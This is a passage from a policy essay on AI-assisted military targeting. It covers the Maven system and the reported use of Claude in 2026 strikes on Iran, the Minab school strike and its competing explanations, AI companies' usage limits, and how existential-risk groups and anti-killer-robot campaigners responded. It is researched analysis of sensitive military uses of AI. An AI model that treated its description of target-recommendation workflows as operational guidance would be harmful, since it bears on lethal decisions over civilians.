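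There is less evidence about accuracy. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 and can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but all the measurements CSIS cites are of speed and staffing.

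### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS puts that at ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the targets, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

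The pace then fell, and after three weeks it had settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, fewer than the 429 a day that Israel struck in the first five weeks in Gaza. Some of the target data was years old, so planners had probably prepared many of the first day's 1,000 targets well in advance. That day's exceptional total is therefore not evidence that software discovered 1,000 new targets overnight.

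By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He also said operators had very little time to check that the packages they reviewed were for legitimate military targets, but gave no figure.

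Cooper had described the division of work differently in March. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, he said that AI could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, but that people would always decide what to shoot and when. Sankar also rejected the idea of "AI picking the targets" in October, saying "That's not what's happening".

Both men are right about the final approval, but Maven reportedly helped draw up and rank the candidates. Neither man addressed how often officers rejected the software's proposals. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance.

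#### The reported role of Claude

The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). One source told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". The Decoder, a German news site on AI, went further, writing that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

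The last claim is probably too strong. The Post credits the suggestions to Maven as a whole, which uses image-recognition models and existing databases as well as a language model. Claude may have found candidates itself, or it may have summarised and sorted candidates from elsewhere. Either would affect what an officer sees. Claude also may not have been the only language model involved. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* that the US government told a court in June 2026 that it had used AI from Elon Musk's data centre to enable strikes on Iran. Grok is made by Musk's company xAI.

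RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that commentators quickly compared the reports about Claude with Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The comparison holds for the speed of the strikes but is weaker for the kind of target, because the categories in the White House's count were command centres, air defences and factories, and nobody has reported that Maven rated Iran's residents by how likely they were to be fighters.

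### The school in Minab

On the first day of strikes, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it, wounding at least 95 people, according to Airwars (2026). The group later named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

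Reports on the cause have appeared in stages. They stress different failures but do not necessarily contradict one another.

#### Old intelligence

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation. American forces were attacking an Iranian naval base, and the school building next door had once been part of it. Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data and so hit the school with a Tomahawk missile. An American official and another person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account.

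Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed the early speculation about AI. An outdated database entry can mislead people even when they don't use AI.

#### Ignored warnings

In July three sources told CNN that senior officers had, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

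An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and left a note, but the people planning the attack missed it because the relevant systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times account reported by The Decoder. Officers may also have seen and skipped a separate warning.

If CNN's account is correct, the software issued alerts that the data was too old, and officers overrode them but still trusted the list of targets. This complicates the usual picture of people deferring to a machine. Maven's supporters could fairly point out that better connections between databases would help with the analyst's note, but they would not help when officers had decided to skip the alerts.

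#### Over-reliance on AI

The third explanation came in September, when Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. The review reportedly found that old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm and reliance on Palantir's system contributed to the strike, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The headline overstates the findings, in which AI is one cause among several. A French summary of the same report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also mentions obsolete images and excessive use of Maven.

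Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The denial and the reported findings can both be true in a narrow sense, because Maven may have worked as designed and passed on a wrong entry it had received, while officers relied on it too much to look for errors. But a product that shows old data next to new data and makes it quick to order a strike could be badly designed for the purpose even if it didn't malfunction.

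The staff cuts came before the war. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had dissolved its work on civilian protection as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. A senior adviser in the programme was among those forced out.

#### Weighing the explanations

Outdated intelligence is the best supported cause, because several news organisations reported it from different officials and it matches the preliminary investigation. It explains how the school got onto the list, and the skipped warnings would explain why it stayed there. Over-reliance on AI, a form of automation bias, would explain why nobody rechecked it, but the evidence for this is mostly Bloomberg's description of a document that is not public.

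An analyst could have spotted this mistake, unlike most of those that Abraham's sources described in Gaza. Part of a naval base had visibly become a school, and one analyst had apparently seen signs of the change. A reviewer with recent images and enough time would probably have removed the building from the list.

That makes the speed of the campaign matter more. Officers who had to prepare 1,000 strikes for one day had a strong reason to skip a check that would have delayed some of them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up such errors. He was more worried about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*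 advises that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. In the Minab case, analysts would also have needed permission to slow down.

#### What the Pentagon has published

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings that its investigators had submitted to Central Command in April. Egypt Independent reported that, according to an official, the delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, yet after more than 120 days the government had not directly accepted blame.

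Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. In September the German news site heise online (2026) reported that the UN regarded the attack as a war crime. Until the Pentagon publishes the investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven nominated the school, or whether an officer looked at it before the strike and for how long.

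According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. He relied on the same safeguard as the Pentagon, saying that a human makes the final decision on strikes. His uncertainty about Claude's role suggests that a company whose model runs on classified networks has little means of checking how the military uses it.

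### What the AI companies' limits cover

By then, Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over the terms for supplying Claude. The Pentagon had previously accepted terms that, as CSIS describes them, restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for "fully autonomous lethal weapons". During a renegotiation in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

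The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Hours after that order, according to Olson, Central Command was using Claude in the attack on Iran.

The restriction on fully autonomous weapons does not forbid target recommendation, though another term might. A program that recommends targets but cannot attack them is not a weapon, and a system that waits for a person's approval, however brief, is not fully autonomous. The definition in Directive 3000.09 leads to the same result, because Claude in Maven does not engage targets and an officer intervenes before the strike.

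The Pentagon's conduct fits this reading. It reportedly used Claude to identify targets while Anthropic was defending the restriction. CSIS describes the dispute as being over whether to remove the limits, not whether the work in Maven had broken them.

The demand for "any lawful use" would also have allowed target recommendation. The two sides disagreed over weapons that could attack without a person's approval, which American policy permits under certain conditions. They had no comparable dispute over software that proposes targets to a person, although the military was reportedly using Claude that way at the time. Anthropic's restriction would not have affected the strike on Minab, because people approved the target.

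A limit that applied to Maven would have to cover the model's recommendations. It could, for instance, forbid the military to use the model's output in a strike unless someone had re-verified the underlying intelligence, or require the Pentagon to report how often officers reject a suggestion. Such terms would be harder to negotiate and monitor than a ban on a type of weapon. An AI company might also argue that verifying targets is the armed forces' legal duty and that a supplier is poorly placed to supervise it. That is a reasonable argument about responsibility, but it leaves verification to the military's own rules, which officers reportedly bypassed before Minab.

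OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX each reached an agreement in 2026 to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. A clause in OpenAI's agreement that covered only autonomous weapons would leave the same gap as Anthropic's, because OpenAI's models could still suggest whom or what to attack as long as a person approved. To close the gap, the agreement would need to address recommendations or set a standard for the approval.

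The critics' argument therefore also holds outside the treaty talks, at least for Anthropic. The company took a commercial risk to keep its restriction, which would matter if the Pentagon wanted to put Claude in charge of a weapon. But the restriction, like the definitions in Geneva and Washington, permits targeting software. Google's employees had objected in 2018 to a much less capable version of Project Maven.

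One supplier's refusal also has limited effect. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted in 2026 that the department could not easily switch to other models because it had depended on a single AI vendor. According to Sankar, by October it had replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others, with no effect on operations. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, and it asked for $2.3 billion for 2027 for Maven and a related battle-management platform.

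## Existential-risk advocates and AI targeting, 2023 to 2026

Three years before the war on Iran, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, published it on 30 May 2023. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes it in full. The warning begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed an appeal against autonomous weapons in 2017, also signed it. Executives from Microsoft and Google did too, but none from Meta, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

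The organisers explained in a preamble that people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. They kept the text brief to make that easier. The text does not mention military AI.

Abraham's report on Lavender appeared ten months later, and several writers soon contrasted it with the statement. On 13 April 2024 Mark O'Connell wrote in The Irish Times that Silicon Valley's "prophets of AI doom" apparently had very little to say about it, and by the end of the column he wrote that they had "nothing to say". In *AI Is Already Being Used to Kill Palestinians in Gaza*, an article for the American magazine In These Times, Bhatti called the executives and "thought leaders" who had warned of extinction "notably silent" on AI that kills people now. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar complaint about the whole AI safety conversation and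 argued that safety failures are already a risk.

These complaints combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that people who warn of extinction said nothing about targeting software, that their idea of risk leaves out the people such software helps to kill, and that their warnings draw attention away from those people.

### What the organisations published

Some existential-risk advocates did discuss AI targeting, contrary to the claim that they were completely silent. The best evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Its spring 2024 newsletter *New Military AI Systems* described how Lavender rated Gaza's residents from 1 to 100, quoted the officer B. on checks that took a few seconds, and gave the Israeli military's denial. It also reported that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts had risen by 1,500%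 in a year.

But the Center for AI Safety took no position on what armies should do about AI targeting software. It noted that human review might put an army at a disadvantage in a fast war, and that operators might make more errors than an AI working alone. It said more work was needed to determine which commitments on military AI would be "both desirable and realistic". In the same issue, it was much more definite about civilian AI. It wanted AI companies' voluntary safety promises made into law, and it praised a Senate proposal that dealt only with extreme risks and would license the developers of the most powerful models.

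That spring, the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to organise the 2015 open letter, published *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, a newsletter for more than 43,000 subscribers that led with the push for a treaty. The institute had supported a conference of West African states in Sierra Leone, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn had given a keynote speech at a conference in Vienna that drew more than 900 people. The newsletter did not mention Lavender, although the report on it had come out in the same month as both conferences.

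The institute gave targeting software much more attention two years later. In *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, Munro and Hehir (2026) wrote about the war on Iran for diplomats, policymakers and journalists. They treated decision-support systems as a subject in their own right and stated that a human in the loop "does not mean there is meaningful human control". They argued that meaningful control requires a predictable and traceable system, and people who make informed moral and legal assessments, limit the types of target and the length, area and scale of the operation, and review any change to the system.

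The limit on scale is the most relevant to Lavender, whose main effect was to lengthen the list of targets. An army that accepted that limit could not nominate tens of thousands of people simply because its software made that possible.

Munro and Hehir also wrote that outsiders struggle to know whether an army used AI in a strike, since only the army can confirm it. They pointed readers to an investigation by Airwars and The Independent into a 2024 strike in Iraq. The investigation produced the first confirmation by any government that an AI-assisted attack had killed a civilian. Munro and Hehir were writing in the institute's own newsletter, so its staff were paying attention to the subject by April 2026.

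In 2024 the same newsletter had covered Lavender only by quoting Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House and linking to a BBC Newsnight item. Lewis told the Vienna conference, "We need more Iron Domes, not more Lavenders", referring to Israel's system for shooting down rockets. The Newsnight item was about reports that AI was identifying targets in Gaza with little human oversight. Hehir had appeared on Newsnight that spring, apparently in the same item, but the Future of Life Institute told its main readership that she had discussed the risk of escalation from autonomous weapons.

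None of this fully answers Bhatti's complaint, which was about prominent individuals. A newsletter written by staff does not represent the views of everyone who signed the statement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is a fair test, because he signed it and his company's model was reportedly used in the strikes on Iran. Munro and Hehir noted in April 2026 that he had not publicly given his views on that use. When he did address the strike on Minab in June, he said he did not know what part Claude had played. But showing that the signatories in general were silent would require searching what several hundred people had said, and neither Bhatti nor O'Connell describes doing so.

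People worried about extinction were not the only ones who paid little attention to AI targeting. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that the media, policymakers and academics often failed to engage with its implications, or actively obscured them. O'Connell and Bhatti's charge holds only in a narrower form. In 2024 the two organisations gave targeting software little space and called for no specific action on it.

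### Whether the deaths fit the idea of existential risk

Existential-risk researchers' definitions explain some of this neglect. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) rank harms by severity. Local harms affect thousands to hundreds of thousands of people in a community or region. A risk becomes catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but humanity can still recover. It is existential if humanity dies out or can never recover its full potential.

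A catastrophe that killed ten per cent of the world's population would kill about 800 million people. The highest figure anyone drew from the Lavender report was O'Connell's in The Irish Times. He multiplied the 37,000 people on the list by 20 permitted civilian deaths each and got nearly three-quarters of a million, a third of Gaza's population. That was a ceiling under extreme assumptions, far above the reported death toll, but it is still less than a thousandth of 800 million. Gaza's entire population is about 1/350 of that number.

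The critics are right that existential-risk research, by definition, does not cover killing on the scale of Gaza. A researcher can accept this and still think the killing is a grave crime.

Grey and Segerie also sort risks by cause, and here the exclusion is harder to justify. Their category of misuse covers people and states that deliberately use AI to do harm, even when the AI "may function exactly as designed". Lavender, as its critics describe it, fits this category well. Yet the chapter's military example is autonomous weapons, which it describes as removing human oversight from lethal decisions. Diplomats in Geneva drew the same boundary, but the idea of misuse doesn't require it, because a state can misuse a program whose output an officer approves.

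The AI Now Institute uses "existential" differently, writing that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present". Bhatti likewise concludes that AI already threatens humanity's existence. The threat to a family whose home is on a target list is total, but this is a different sense of "existential", and using it does not show that researchers have applied their own definition inconsistently.

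The institute has a better argument that does not depend on the word. It expects armies to build future autonomous weapons on today's targeting software. If no one can show that the present systems are reliable, there is little reason to trust more capable ones built on them. This argument should persuade someone who worries only about extinction, because it makes Lavender an early test of whether institutions can control AI under pressure.

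#### The arithmetic of future lives

Some critics object less to the definition than to the calculation that makes extinction outweigh everything else. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes this objection to longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate decisions made now. Longtermists estimate the value of preventing extinction by multiplying the reduction in its probability, p, by the number of lives at stake, N.

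Suppose a trillion people could live in the future. Work that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth

p × N = 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives.

By this calculation, a tiny, unmeasurable improvement is worth more than preventing every death in the Gaza war. Loi and colleagues reply that the probabilities come from polls of experts about unprecedented events, so the result looks more precise than the evidence justifies. They add that the calculation cannot account for human dignity and rights. In their view, the method is "designed to override" concern for people alive today, and the two sides cannot have a real dialogue as long as it prevails.

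The objection is strong against anyone who sets priorities purely by this formula. It is weaker against the 2023 statement, which people can support without counting future generations. A 1% chance that everyone now alive will die amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. The statement also describes reducing extinction risk as a priority "alongside" other risks, not above them, so signing it does not mean agreeing that the deaths in Gaza matter less.

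Loi and colleagues also suggest how present abuses could contribute to existential risk. Human rights violations can erode democracy, which makes it harder for countries to cooperate and so to deal with a threat to everyone. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as an AI with the wrong goals. They suspect longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but concede that this suspicion needs empirical research. If they are right, an army that automates target lists and faces no consequences would be a concern for existential-risk researchers, even though the direct death toll is far below their threshold.

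### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns

The complaint that existential risk is a distraction predates the Lavender report. In 2023 the journal Nature told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as the 2024 article *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The organisers of the extinction statement had presented the two concerns as compatible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* includes a call to confront the threat to human existence while also grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment".

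Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about existential risk from AI displaces concern about its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

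Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

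The table shows how the headlines about extinction affected people's ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the number would be negative. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value under 0.05 as statistically significant.

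| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
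| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative, and it falls just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only significant effect is positive. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

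The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* was published on LessWrong, a forum popular with people concerned about existential risk. It treats this result as conclusive and calls the claim of distraction "simply" untrue. That goes too far, because the participants read a handful of headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of news coverage, lobbying and grants. Participants could also rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a foundation that funds one project has less money for another, and a minister's time is limited.

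The study provides even less evidence about targeting software. Its questions about immediate harms covered problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so a participant could be very worried about all of these without having heard of Lavender. People on the other side of this argument often leave out war too. When Loi and colleagues describe the present harms that AlgorithmWatch works on, they mention election misinformation, data centres, the conditions of workers who train AI, and discrimination.

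Evidence about money would be more telling. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That shows one funder's priorities, but to show diversion, a critic would need reason to think the money would otherwise have gone to work on targeting, and the paper doesn't offer one. The claim of diversion is therefore unproven for military AI, and the experiments make it doubtful for public opinion. Fabrizio Gilardi's own reading, in a University of Zurich release, was that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

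### What safety institutes and civilian laws leave out

The critics have a stronger case about the institutions that governments have built. From late 2023, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test powerful models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union committed to a network of these institutes. Lavender had been in the news for weeks, but Megivern writes in *The Era of AI-Generated War Crimes* that the participants did not address military AI. Blueprint for Free Speech reports in *Military turn from major AI labs threatens race to the bottom* that the network does not cover military AI.

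Claude is the kind of general-purpose model that the institutes exist to test. An institute could examine whether Claude would help someone make a biological weapon, yet have no mandate to ask how often it proposed the wrong building as a target to an American officer. The first test would also reveal little about the second question. The AI Now Institute argues that no one can judge such systems "in the abstract", because their reliability depends on the particular use, and that military and corporate secrecy prevents independent assessors from examining that use.

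The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws a similar line. Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the preamble calls international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For high-risk civilian systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, the act requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. Lavender's reviewers reportedly lacked similar safeguards. The act leaves the approval of air strikes to the law of armed conflict, which has no equivalent rule about software.

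These exemptions have ordinary reasons, since EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and armies do not let civilian inspectors into classified systems. Nothing suggests that existential-risk advocates asked for military AI to be left out, but they put a great deal of hope in the resulting institutions. In the spring of 2024 the Future of Life Institute welcomed a new safety institute in Canada and a partnership between the American and British ones, and called meetings like the Seoul summit "essential". It did not object there to the omissions from the summit's agenda.

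The United Nations was also slow to address military uses of AI. The General Assembly first considered them in 2024, after it had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

### How far the replies reach

Defenders of the existential-risk community can argue that researchers specialise. People who study engineered pandemics do not usually campaign about landmines, and no one accuses them of indifference. This is a reasonable defence of an individual researcher, but it defends the whole field only if somebody else is covering targeting software. The safety institutes leave the subject to military bodies, and the main military negotiation is about autonomous weapons instead. The argument also does little to defend the Future of Life Institute, which chose to work on military AI and employs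 a head of military AI governance.

Another defence appeals to the size of the stakes. Under the principle *Big bang, low bar*, the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. This is a good reason to study extinction even if the odds are small. It may also explain why targeting software goes unaddressed, but it does not justify omitting target lists from a campaign about military AI that already exists, where adding them would take fairly little effort.

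#### The campaign for a treaty

The Future of Life Institute's strongest answer to its critics is its long record of practical work on AI that kills people. According to the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the 2015 letter now has 34,378 signatures and a 2018 pledge has 5,218. The institute has also made films about autonomous weapons, runs a public database of them and publishes a guide for diplomats. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, behave very unpredictably or operate beyond meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest.

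This work, however, concerns weapons that fire themselves, which the Future of Life Institute defines as weapons that "identify, select, and kill human targets without human intervention". That definition excludes Lavender, as do the American and Geneva definitions. *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, says the expert group in Geneva has no remit to deal with such software. Blueprint for Free Speech likewise expected that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the kind of targeting seen in Gaza.

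Some of the institute's language could be read to cover software like Lavender. Signatories of the 2018 pledge agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". If B.'s description of his job is accurate, the army had delegated much of that decision while keeping a person in the procedure. The treaty could also be written more broadly. At the Vienna conference, an expert suggested that states agree on the norm first and stop arguing about definitions, and the institute's newsletter compared this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which doesn't define a biological weapon. States could apply an open-ended rule on human control to an officer with a target list. However, the institute reported the idea as a way past years of deadlock over autonomous weapons, not as a way to cover targeting software.

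A treaty of the kind it wants would still do some good. An army with one program that nominates people as targets and another that tracks them to their homes could one day send drones to kill them, with no officer or air crew involved. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit that last step. It would not have changed any of the reported strikes in Gaza, or the one on the school in Minab, because people approved and carried out all of them.

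#### Military AI as a cause of catastrophe

Some researchers have treated military AI as part of the study of catastrophic risk. Radeljić cites *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 chapter by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke in an introduction to existential risk studies, published the year before the Lavender report.

Military AI could lead to catastrophe through escalation. Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots has compared this to the stock market crashes that occur when trading algorithms react to one another, except that nobody can halt a war the way an exchange can halt trading. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. The Center for AI Safety recalled rumours that Presidents Biden and Xi would agree in November 2023 to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they made no such commitment at that meeting.

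This concern extends to decision-support software. Even if a person makes the final decision to launch, AI could start a nuclear war if a program gives a commander a false warning with only a few minutes to respond, and the commander trusts it too readily.

Anyone who ranks software by its potential for catastrophe will put a nuclear warning system near the top of the list and Lavender near the bottom, because Hamas had no means of escalating to a global war. In that analysis, the people Lavender wrongly marked would matter only as evidence of how officers behave. That evidence is still valuable, because an officer who accepts a nuclear warning without checking it has much in common with one who accepts a name from Lavender. Methods that gave officers enough time and independent information to check a warning might also help them check a name.

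The AI Now Institute sees strong evidence for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous testing shows that systems are fit for their stated purpose. That standard would apply to Lavender, Maven and a nuclear warning system alike, because it does not depend on how many people could die or whether someone signs off each attack. Armies would resist it, and Ukraine would have a strong case for an exception. Yet it resembles what existential-risk advocates already ask of AI companies. In the newsletter that described Lavender, the Center for AI Safety argued that companies racing one another could not be trusted to keep voluntary safety promises. Armies at war are under more pressure than those companies, but the Center did not call for binding rules on armies in that newsletter.

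## How campaigners against killer robots responded, 2023 to 2026

For more than a decade after it began, Stop Killer Robots sought binding rules for armies only on autonomous weapons. The reports from Gaza made that focus harder to defend. By June 2026 the campaign was asking armies to stop basing targeting decisions on AI, but the treaty it wants would still not cover targeting software.

### First responses to the reports from Gaza

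The campaign was making progress toward a treaty when the war in Gaza began. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to negotiate one by 2026, and in November states at the UN General Assembly adopted their first resolution on killer robots, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions*. +972 Magazine published its account of the Gospel at the end of that month and its report on Lavender in April 2024.

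Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* said that the targeting program Lavender was "not an autonomous weapon", because a person decides on each strike and people carry it out. But it added that Lavender's use showed two of the main problems with autonomous weapons: a loss of meaningful human control and "digital dehumanisation".

Stop Killer Robots' 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* defined digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions, or take actions, that harm them. Lavender reduced each man it rated to a set of characteristics in surveillance data. This objection differs from the one about errors, since a program that never mistook a civilian for a militant would still reduce people to data. It also applies whether a person or a machine carries out the attack, so it covers Lavender as well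 as a drone that attacks by itself.

The idea is very broad, though. A Ukrainian program that draws a red frame around a Russian soldier also turns a person into data, and so does a bank that refuses a loan because of a credit score. Most people would think it much worse than either to bomb a civilian whose phone habits looked suspicious. The term explains why campaigners connect targeting software with autonomous weapons, but it is a poor guide to which uses of software are worst.

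The Lavender statement ended with a call for international law on "autonomy in weapons systems". By the campaign's own classification, that law would not apply to Lavender. In a March 2025 version of its frequently asked questions, the campaign wrote that the Gospel, Lavender and Project Maven are not weapons and "do not fall under the purview" of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The critics agreed with the campaign on this, the main legal point. The campaign explained that keeping the categories apart "allows us to lobby effectively for new international law".

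In August 2024 Stop Killer Robots (2024) told diplomats at the expert group in Geneva that it was "horrified" by reports of Israeli software that suggested people to strike, with minimal human approval. It asked governments that promote "responsible" military AI whether the current practice was responsible or acceptable. It said states should prevent unacceptable uses "alongside" making rules on autonomous weapons. The speaker then returned to autonomous weapons and did not ask the group to add targeting software to its draft.

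### The wider mandate and the "pipeline of harm"

Nicole van Rooijen, who had worked for the ICRC in Gaza and elsewhere, became executive director of Stop Killer Robots in January 2025. In its *Annual Report 2025*, she wrote that the campaign had made a "strategic decision" to expand its mandate to include AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors".

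She added that the primary objective, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, "remains unchanged". She presented other work on norms partly as a way to build momentum and pressure for that treaty. The new mission statement also puts the treaty first, then adds support for "legal and other norms" that ensure meaningful human control, counter digital dehumanisation and reduce automated harm.

Van Rooijen calls one of the new areas of work the "pipeline of harm". Her point is that the attack comes at the end of a long process, and that people can suffer harm well before it. The steps are:

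1. A company or public authority collects personal data without people's informed consent.
2. Somebody misuses the data to control them.
3. The data goes into algorithms that can pick out individuals as targets.
4. An attack follows. Van Rooijen describes autonomous weapons as "merely the endpoint" of the process.

The reports from Gaza show how this can work, from Israeli intelligence intercepting phone calls to Lavender rating people and homes being bombed. Privacy International, which sits on the campaign's steering committee, makes a similar argument about the first step in *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warning that anyone's personal data "could end up training a lethal algorithm".

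The pipeline gives campaigners more places to intervene. A treaty on autonomous weapons would regulate only the last step, but a cloud company can refuse to store intercepted calls, as Microsoft eventually did, and a court can rule on how an authority collected its data. The campaign has also begun to approach investors. In 2025 it launched an investor statement with the Italian fund manager Etica Funds, but the statement supports a treaty on autonomous weapons rather than limits on targeting software.

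As a description of AI targeting, however, the pipeline has gaps. It is supposed to end with an autonomous weapon, but in Gaza the process ended with a human crew dropping an ordinary bomb. It also involves personal data, which some targeting doesn't need. American forces hit the school in Minab because of an outdated record about a building, not because of data about the children, and Ukrainian gunners can find a howitzer in drone video without personal data. The pipeline best describes software that searches a population for suspects. Van Rooijen also acknowledged that the campaign does not aim to be the expert at every stage.

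The submission to the Secretary-General, who was preparing a report on military AI other than autonomous weapons, discussed the law in more detail. The campaign argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons "alone may not be enough". It wrote that strikes on software-generated targets with only nominal human approval "do not sit far from" strikes by an autonomous weapon, and that an army could turn targeting software into an autonomous weapon by connecting it to a platform that attacks the targets on its list. The campaign asked states to consider the other legal instruments needed to preserve human control, but did not describe any.

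### From concern to a moratorium

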